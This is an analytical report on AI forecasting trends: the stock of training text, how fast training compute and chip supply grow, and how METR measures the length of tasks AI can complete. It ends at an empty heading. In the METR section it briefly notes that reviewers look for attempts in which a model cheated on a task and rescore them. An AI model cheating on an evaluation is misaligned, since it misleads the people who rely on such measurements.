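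### Training data in late 2026

Until spring 2025, the largest known datasets followed the 2024 projection closely. Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion, or 2.4 times as many, for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later. On that trend, the largest dataset would have been about 86 trillion tokens in April 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was released that month, according to SemiAnalysis, which tracks AI hardware and models, and DeepSeek says it was trained on "more than 32T" tokens. DeepSeek is only one developer, but it is a prominent one, and its flagship model used about as much text as Alibaba's had a year earlier.

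An exception is gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. Epoch's table lists its training dataset at 150 trillion tokens, half the effective stock. OpenAI disclosed only that the dataset had "trillions of tokens" and that training took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Epoch seems to have estimated the 150 trillion from training compute, which it puts at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model uses about 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, and dividing that compute by six times 5.1 billion gives about 160 trillion tokens.

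That calculation counts every token the model processed, including repeats. Dataset size is supposed to count each piece of data only once, according to Our World in Data's notes on Epoch's data (2026). The entry for the smaller gpt-oss-20b also suggests that the larger model's figure includes repeats, since it lists only 23 trillion tokens although OpenAI describes a single dataset for both models. If the larger model went over similar text several times, its 150 trillion tokens can be compared with the effective stock of 300 trillion, which allows for repetition. A count of distinct tokens should instead be compared with the stock of distinct usable text, about 100 trillion tokens. Using the wrong stock can move the projected date by more than a year.

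This heavily overtrained model used about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. With Grok 4's compute and the same number of tokens per parameter, OpenAI would have needed ten times as many tokens, or 1,500 trillion, which is more than the top of Epoch's range for the effective stock.

Recent research suggests that repetition has limits close to those Epoch assumed. *Scaling data-constrained language models*, the 2023 study that Epoch relied on, found that repeating text a few times is nearly as good as training on new text, but that the benefit of further repetition falls sharply. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a later stage in which more repetition makes a model worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. Its own experiments trained a model with only 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens, so they don't show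 where that stage begins for a frontier model. Repetition seems to be more useful in the fine-tuning that follows the main training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same compute, repeating a small set of worked reasoning examples could beat training on a larger set.

Developers also train on text that models have written. The most cautious way to do this is to rework human text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) introduced SynPro, a system that learns to produce new versions of existing documents. It is rewarded for writing coherently, staying faithful to the source, and concentrating on what the model hasn't yet learned. Such rewriting makes the stock harder to define, because a dataset of 100 trillion tokens could contain ten versions of the same 10 trillion. The supply of model-written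 text depends mostly on compute. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI's models were already producing around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

Reinforcement learning may reduce demand for human text even more. In this type of training, a model tries to solve problems and learns from whether its answers are correct. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. Epoch expects human-written datasets to grow more slowly as more training compute goes into such methods. Growth in pretraining, the stage that uses most of the text, has also paused. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve performance, neither of which involves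 a lack of text.

Epoch's newest statement on the question is again *AI in 2030*. In it, Epoch still estimates the stock of human-written text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. It expects that developers could use all of this text before 2030, especially if they overtrain, but that images, video and synthetic text would keep data as a whole from running out by that year. Epoch seems to have lost interest in the date since publishing *AI in 2030*. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, tracks compute, chips and data centers but has no figure for dataset growth or for when text will run out.

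### Was the first date wrong, and can anyone check the second?

High-quality text did not run out before 2026, because there was much more of it than Epoch had thought. The demand side of the 2022 model was still about right, since the largest training dataset reached the estimated stock on schedule. Allowing for growth, that stock was about 12 trillion tokens in spring 2024. Llama 3's dataset passed it in April, within a few months of both median dates. A year later, Qwen3's dataset passed even the top of the 90% interval, although the comparison is imperfect because Epoch had estimated only English text and Qwen3 was also trained on other languages.

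It seems fairer to attribute the error in the 2022 projection's date to a mistake about supply than to a failure of its conditions. The projection assumed that developers needed the kinds of text they usually used. A break in the trend of dataset growth can't explain why the date was too early, because growth sped up, which would have brought the date forward. One could argue that the other condition, no major advances in data efficiency, failed in 2023. But if every discovery that more text is usable counted as a failure of that condition, no error in the estimated stock of text could ever make the projection wrong.

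The 2024 interval is much harder to judge because it has only just opened, and it can't be shown to be too early until 2032 has passed. So far no developer has disclosed a dataset as large as the effective stock. If the largest dataset today is still about 36 trillion tokens and growth of 2.4x a year resumes now, it will reach 300 trillion in spring 2029, a year later than the median but well inside the interval. The compute figures are more consistent with the median date. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. It used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredth of the amount at which a compute-optimal model would use up the stock. If training compute grows 5x a year, it will reach that amount in mid-2028.

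All of this depends on what developers choose to publish, and the most advanced ones publish very little. Epoch had no reported dataset sizes for GPT-4 or Gemini when it fitted its 2024 trend. Published figures differ even for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download. NVIDIA's description of the model lists its text training data as "More than 10 Trillion Tokens" and how it was collected as undisclosed, while DeepSeek reports more than three times that amount.

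Researchers disagree on whether human-written training text has already run out. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), by a group at Stanford, assumes that the high-quality public text used for frontier training has "been exhausted". *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation*, from the same month, predicts this will happen "within a few years" and cites Epoch's 2022 paper. Both claims are introductory remarks with citations, and neither study measured how much text was left. The widespread use of repetition and synthetic data isn't good evidence of a shortage either, since developers would use both anyway if they were cheaper or worked better than searching for more web pages.

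An outsider therefore probably couldn't tell whether a leading developer had used up the stock of human-written text. The size of its dataset wouldn't be enough to tell, because much of a very large dataset could be synthetic or repeated text, and a developer with a small one might already have rejected everything else on the web as useless. For outsiders to know, the developer would have to publish how many distinct tokens of human-written text it used, how much more it had collected, and why it left the rest out.

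## How fast training compute grows: successive estimates since 2018

Epoch's projection that training text will run out in 2028 depends partly on how fast training compute grows. In 2018 OpenAI found that compute was growing more than tenfold a year. Since 2022, Epoch's estimates for notable models have stayed between 4x and 5x a year, and its newest figure for the largest language models is 5x. The later estimates are lower mostly because they include later years, when the largest training runs grew more slowly.

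### OpenAI's 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. The trend ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which took about 300,000 times as much compute to train.

OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. When a paper described the model in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips did useful work at a third of their rated speed. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within 10%. OpenAI aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three, but its estimate for Google's translation system GNMT, an important data point, was less certain. The production version of GNMT had used 10 to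 100 times as much compute as the version OpenAI could calculate, so OpenAI multiplied its figure by about 32, the geometric mean.

The doubling time in OpenAI's analysis has changed slightly since publication. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day after the analysis, quotes doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law, the long-run growth in chip performance. OpenAI's text now gives 3.4 months and two years.

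OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term. The trend had not continued by May 2020, when GPT-3 came out. At 3.4 months per doubling, the largest run would by then have reached about 600 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, by the estimates available in 2021. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022) still used the 3.4-month rate to extrapolate training costs. It concluded that such growth was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun.

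### Epoch's 2022 study

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues used data on 123 models, compared with OpenAI's 15. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, which Epoch later summarized as 4x a year. Their estimate before rounding was 5.6 months, or 4.4x a year.

To find out why their result differed from OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues repeated the analysis on the period OpenAI had studied, September 2012 to December 2017. Using 31 models, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2 months). OpenAI's measurement therefore held up quite well for that period, but growth did not continue at that rate in later years.

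The change after 2017 could mean either that a single trend had slowed down, or that companies had started a separate line of very large models in late 2015 and OpenAI had mixed these with the rest. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, partly because it fitted the years after 2017 better. Using 16 large models, they estimated that compute for this group doubled only every 9.9 months. They had picked out these models by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They acknowledged that the slower growth might be noise.

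The large-model trend in "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" was probably too slow, at least as a guide to what came next. The trend line was at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022. Extended at the same rate, it reaches 1.4 × 10²⁵ by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which used about 35 times as much. Doubling every 5.6 months, the paper's overall rate, would have given 1.3 × 10²⁶, about a quarter of Grok 4's compute.

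### The 2024 update and the current figures

By May 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates. It found that training compute for notable models had grown 4.1x a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x, and it recommended "4-5x" as a summary, based on its judgment of several fits. Frontier models, which Epoch now defined as the ten largest at release, had grown 5.3x a year since 2010 but 4.2x since 2018. Notable language models had grown 9.5x a year since 2017, because they started far behind the largest systems and caught up around 2020. After that, the largest language models grew about 5x a year.

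Epoch checked its range of 4x to 5x a year by projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This gave 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on either side of Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The test is weak because Epoch had used GPT-4 to estimate the growth rates. Using only models from before GPT-3, it got 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, which would put GPT-4 anywhere from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 90% interval for the frontier rate was 5.9x to 8.0x, so an analyst in 2020 would have ruled out the 5.3x that the same definition gave four years later.

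Grok 4 is a better test because it came out after the update. Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from that point would give between 4.5 × 10²⁶ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and Epoch's figure for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶, falls within that range. This is a good result for such a simple projection, but it is only one model and the compute figure is an estimate.

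The figure for notable models has since risen slightly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* still quoted 4.1x in April 2025. By September, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave 4.4x, although Epoch's results table gave 4.7x.

Epoch AI's newest estimate is that training compute for frontier language models grows 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its dashboard still showed this figure in November 2026. The dashboard also put total growth since 2020 at about 10,000x, which would take 5.7 years at 5x a year. The trend line therefore probably ends in the second half of 2025, so the estimate probably doesn't show that compute grew 5x in 2026.

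| Published | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 15 prominent results | 2012 to 2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| 2022 | 98 milestone models | 2010 to 2022 | 4.4x (rounded to 4x) | 5.6 months |
| 2024 | Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| 2025 | 428 notable models | 2010 to 2025 | 4.7x (4.4x in the text) | 5.4 months |
| 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

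Only the first of these revisions is large. The 2022 interval, converted to yearly growth, is 3.8x to 5.3x, which contains every later figure in the table. The increase from 4.7x to 5x doesn't show that growth accelerated, because the two rows cover different models and periods.

### What two AlphaGo models do to the trend

The 2024 update left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, both from October 2017. Epoch AI published its fits for frontier models with and without them, so readers can see how much those two models change the results. It tried a straight line, a line that bends once, and a line that can jump and change slope, and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how closely each one fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

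| Shape of trend | Recent growth with both models (BIC) | Recent growth without them (BIC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 5.3x a year (239) | 5.3x a year (222) |
| Bend in January 2018 | 3.3x a year (201) | 4.2x a year (202) |
| Jump and new slope in mid-2018 | 4.4x a year (195) | 4.8x a year (203) |

Including the two models barely changes the straight-line fit, because 2017 is close to the middle of the period. They affect a bent line more because they sit right at the bend and pull it upward, which makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. The slowdown appears with or without them, but including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x per year, a difference that compounds to a factor of about three over five years.

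Epoch described the bent line with 3.3x growth as the best fit when the AlphaGo models are included, but the line with a jump, which gives 4.4x, does better by Epoch's own scores. That line can leave the two models before the break and then drop, so they don't lower the later slope. An analyst who reported only "the best fit" could therefore have given either figure for the same data.

Outliers can also change which other models count as setting a compute record. In an appendix on such models, Sevilla and colleagues counted nine from 2016 to 2022 without the two AlphaGo systems but seven with them, because several later models no longer broke the record once those were included.

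Epoch made the exclusion because most of the compute had gone into simulating games to generate training data, unlike in most modern AI. This reason was sensible in 2024 and didn't depend on how the exclusion affected the trend. It would be harder to defend now that reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of the compute for language models too.

The compute estimates for these models have also changed, by far more than any of the growth rates. The comparison with GPT-3 implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's later table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, roughly 300 times less, which would make AlphaGo Zero only the fifth-largest model at its release. Epoch AI gives no reason in the table, but the new figure may leave out the simulated games. If the new figure is also right for what OpenAI was measuring, the last point on the 2018 chart was far too high. But OpenAI's growth rate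 doesn't depend on that point. In Epoch AI's table, compute rises 14,000-fold in the four years from AlexNet to GNMT, a doubling every 3.5 months. No model in the table then used more compute than GNMT until May 2018.

### Growth in AI chips

Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, so Epoch AI also tracks that supply. It first estimated that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019. In January 2026, it estimated growth of 3.3x a year since 2022 for chips from all major designers. The inclusion of other designers explains almost none of the increase between the two estimates.

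The newer dataset lists each designer separately, so this can be checked easily. It measures sales in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. NVIDIA's sales rose from about 74,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2022 to 832,000 in the third quarter of 2024, or 3.4x a year. Comparing the second quarters gives 3.1x. NVIDIA's sales therefore grew about as fast as the whole industry's.

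The later starting year doesn't explain the increase either. Between the same two third quarters, NVIDIA's installed computing power grew only 2.1x a year in the older series. The older figure also measures the stock of working chips, while the newer one is a trend in quarterly sales, even though Epoch's summary calls it "total available computing capacity". After a surge in sales, the stock grows more slowly than sales until it catches up. But in the older data, even the computing power added each quarter grew only about 2x to 2.5x a year over this period. Most of the revision therefore seems to come from new estimates of how many chips NVIDIA sold. The older method inferred the mix of chips from known data centers, which covered about a fifth of NVIDIA's data center revenue. The newer one relies more on financial disclosures.

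In October 2026 Epoch AI lowered its estimate again, finding that quarterly additions of computing power had grown 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing about 6x in 2023. The earlier estimate of 3.3x averaged the 2023 boom with the slower growth that followed. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next chips. The new estimate is close to the original 2.3x mostly by coincidence, because the original measured growth in the installed stock since 2019 rather than in new sales since 2024.

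Some developers have added computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025.

### Two reasons to expect a slowdown

Training compute has grown faster than chip supply partly because developers train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the largest language-model training runs has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods and may overtake one that started earlier. Extending a run by a month is worthwhile only if it improves the model more than starting a month later with better chips and methods would.

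A simple version of this argument reproduces Epoch's central estimate. If methods improve 3x a year and chips get 1.35x more computing power per dollar, the longest sensible run is

12 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 8.6 months

Epoch projects that the largest runs will reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how fast methods improve. If they improve 2x a year, the limit is about 12 months, and if they improve 6x a year, it is less than six months. Once run length stops growing, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6x, unless developers added chips faster to compensate. Epoch mentions this possibility, so the projection depends on how developers respond as well as on the trends.

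Epoch AI's essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points to another limit. Larger clusters take longer to plan and build, so developers must commit more money before they know whether the previous generation paid off. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. A company that waited for each such site to open before starting one ten times as large would grow only 3x a year. Companies overlap their projects, but the more they do, the more they bet on demand that doesn't exist yet.

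Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the computing power of the largest single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, but did not expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. The dashboard lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the record will grow only about 2.2x a year from November 2026 until then. Developers can spread one training run across several sites, so the size of the largest data center doesn't strictly limit training compute.

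### The largest known runs of 2025 and 2026

The known runs of 2025 showed no slowdown. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶, both from February, followed by Grok 4 in July. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. If compute had continued to grow 4x to 5x a year, the largest run in December 2026 would be around 3.5 × 10²⁷ to 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven to ten times Grok 4's.

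This is weak evidence that growth has stopped. About 14 months also passed between Gemini Ultra and Grok 3, which raised the record sevenfold. The hardware for a much larger run now exists. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At OpenAI's old assumption of one-third utilization, Colossus 2 could complete about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, which would be on the trend. Developers may not have used a site that way, though, because they also need chips to serve users and run experiments.

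The main difficulty is that developers no longer publish enough to settle how fast training compute is growing. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed large models as a possible cause of the slowdown they saw in 2022, and the gaps have since become much larger. In Epoch AI's table, which runs to September 2025, the newest general-purpose Google model is Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024. Seven models in the table are newer than Grok 4, and the largest of them took about 3% as much compute as Grok 4 did. Most of the seven are open-weight models, whose developers publish more details. If the largest models are the most likely to be missing, a trend line through the rest will underestimate recent growth.

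The compute estimates for models that do appear can also be wrong by a lot. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, Epoch's estimates imply growth of 4.2x a year. If Grok 4 took half as much compute as Epoch estimates, the rate would be 3.7x, and if it took twice as much, 4.9x. An error in one recent estimate could therefore change the growth rate more than most of Epoch's revisions since 2022 have. It could also have legal consequences, since some laws define the models they cover by training compute.

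Data on companies' total computing power fills only part of the gap. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over several years. Measured as electrical power, it was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. But OpenAI divides that capacity between training, experiments and serving users, and a company could triple its capacity without training a larger model. For 2026, outsiders mostly have chip sales and satellite images of data centers, which they can use to estimate the largest possible training run.

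## How long a task AI can complete: METR's doubling time from seven months to under four

In March 2025 METR reported that the length of task AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since November 2026 its headline figure has been 3.6 months. Progress has been faster in recent years, but part of the drop comes from starting the trend line later. By the end of 2025, METR's first task set, TH1, already gave a doubling time of 3.6 months for models released since 2024. METR's changes to its tasks and analysis have shifted individual models' scores more than they have shifted the trend.

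### From test results to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues built TH1 from 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. One HCAST task, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation, takes an expert about 9 minutes. Another, writing a program to convert data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

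METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable timings.

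Each model then attempts each task several times, usually eight in the 2025 study and, more recently, six. METR gives the model tools for running code and counts every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the model has to reach a threshold based on human performance to succeed. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated, and rescore them.

Next, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

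P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length in human working time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so a family of 20 tasks counts about 4.5 times as much as a single task, instead of 20 times.

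The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon would thus succeed on roughly 80% of 12-minute tasks. Because the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the model would also succeed on roughly 20% of five-hour tasks.

GPT-5's 50% time horizon on TH1 was a little over two hours, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of about that length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

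Finally, METR fits a trend line to the horizons of the frontier models, much as Epoch does for training compute.

### The 2025 result and the first signs of a faster pace

Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, nearly twelve doublings. The fitted doubling time was 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this trend than in any one model's horizon, because errors in the tasks tend to shift every model's horizon in the same direction.

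The paper also noted that progress might have sped up. o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the doubling time for 2024 models alone was 143 days. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, the doubling time was about 70 days. That figure is probably too short because the benchmark's time labels may understate how long its easier tasks take an outside contractor, which would make older models look weaker and growth look faster.

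The evidence for a speed-up was thin. METR's first estimate of a faster pace rested on only six data points, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, against 210 days historically. The 2024 figure is over 40 days longer than the one in METR's paper, which shows how unstable single-year estimates are. There had been arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by that August. ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

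### TH1.1 and the fall in GPT-4's score

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR wanted more long tasks because it had too few to measure the best models precisely. The change lowered the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

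However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new set, and it estimated the length of the others. In TH1, it had timed people on 6 of the 14 long tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 (95% interval) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
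| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 is a poor test of how the new tasks affect the trend. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it reused their TH1 scores, and those three models strongly influence the slope because they are much older than the rest. The period is also so long that changes to recent scores have little effect. Horizons doubled about 13 times from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. TH1.1 raised the horizon of Opus 4.5 by 11%, which adds only 0.15 doublings and shortens the doubling time between those two models by about 1%.

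The newer models had no such anchor, and their scores moved apart:

| Model | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

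A lower score for an old model makes later progress look faster. The later GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 750 days apart. The TH1 scores imply a doubling every 147 days between them, and the TH1.1 scores imply one every 116 days. Updating only the Opus 4.5 score gives 143 days, while updating only the GPT-4 score gives 118. Nearly all of the apparent acceleration between these two models therefore comes from the lower score for GPT-4, which was already more than two years old.

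METR attributes the change to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It points out that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is inside the old interval. But it is only just inside, and the interval is meant to show how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 kept 155 of the old tasks, about two thirds of its total, so the change is larger than the intervals suggest.

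METR also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. When it changed only the software and kept the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of that was chance, since models' results vary between runs. METR attributes only a small share of the revision to the software, because switching systems barely changed the horizons of the three models it tested with both on the new tasks.

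### A penalty that stretched the longest horizons

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the logistic curves. It had meant to choose the h and β that made each model's results most likely, but its code also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which favored flatter curves. METR had no good reason to think that the true slopes were close to zero.

Flattening a curve has opposite effects on strong and weak models. Rearranging the formula for success gives

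h = t × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1 ÷ β)

where p is the share of tasks of length t that the model completes. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.56, its horizon is 11.9 hours, and with a slightly flatter slope of 0.52, it is 14.4 hours. For a weak model that completes 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 5.0 minutes to 4.2.

These are made-up numbers, but the real effect was similar. The correction lowered METR's February estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours and 59 minutes. It also generally raised 80% horizons, which the penalty had pushed down.

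### What else could move the 12-hour figure

After finding one mistake, METR checked how much its other choices affected its estimates. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time, because few tasks were hard enough to show where the model's success curve should cross 50%.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
| --- | --- |
| Other curve shapes | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
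| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Allowing for errors in task length | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Counting no task as longer than eight hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| A different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

All of these changes except the last lower the horizons of the best models. METR's analysis so gives some reason to think the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high, although most of the alternative estimates fall within the published interval.

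The shape of the curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. Such a failure is almost impossible on a steep logistic curve, so the fitting procedure flattens the curve, which pushes the 50% point outward. METR demonstrated this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

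METR also tried other curves, and tested each one by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted these results best. METR's published method estimates a separate slope for each model, but this result suggests that the data are too noisy for that.

The test using only private tasks shows most clearly how much a few tasks can change the estimate. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from four RE-Bench tasks, less than 2% of the set. Claude Opus 4.5 had completed them between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 completed them between 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine, since Opus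 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimization problem. Even so, another reasonable choice of tasks would have given a much lower headline estimate.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Even if these errors are random, they bias the longest horizons upward, because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately those that METR overestimated, and those tasks determine the scores of the best models.

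METR can't remove these errors, so it deliberately added more, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This produced the reduction of about 30%. The method assumes the trend continues where there is no data, and METR treats the result as very uncertain.

### Running out of hard tasks

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's test tasks. The tasks used to estimate the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, and no task in TH1.1 was longer than 30 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of failures.

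Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the TH1.1 pace since 2023. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and wrote that it had become very hard to tell models of different ability apart at this level.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound like this is hard to include in a trend fit. Treating it as exactly 16 hours understates the rate of progress if the true horizon is longer, but leaving it out discards the strongest model.

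### TH2 and the 3.6-month figure

Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks, TH2, on 20 November 2026. TH2 includes more open-ended tasks than the original set and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models and gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. The update also covers work that requires judgment, at which models are weaker.

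TH2 can measure longer time horizons, but its task lengths are less certain because most of its human completion times are estimates, as those of the long tasks in TH1.1 already were. Measuring them would be slow and expensive. To time three people on each of 30 forty-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,600 hours of work, more than the 2,529 hours that all the human attempts in the 2025 study took. Many of the new attempts would probably fail, as about half did on the longer tasks in that study.

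Whether 3.6 months is an acceleration depends on which older figure it is compared with. At about 110 days, it is shorter than the 131 days that TH1.1 gave for the period since 2023, longer than its 89 days since 2024, and almost identical to the TH1 figure since 2024. The original figure was seven months, but Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, which makes the update look like a small change. Four months is much closer to the TH1.1 trend since 2023.

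The November figure therefore suggests that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 continued as models moved on to much longer tasks, but it isn't evidence that progress sped up during 2026. When TH1.1 came out, *METR Time Horizons* interpreted it as growth of 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. By November 2026 the headline rate was still 10x a year.

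### Do a few tasks drive the trend?

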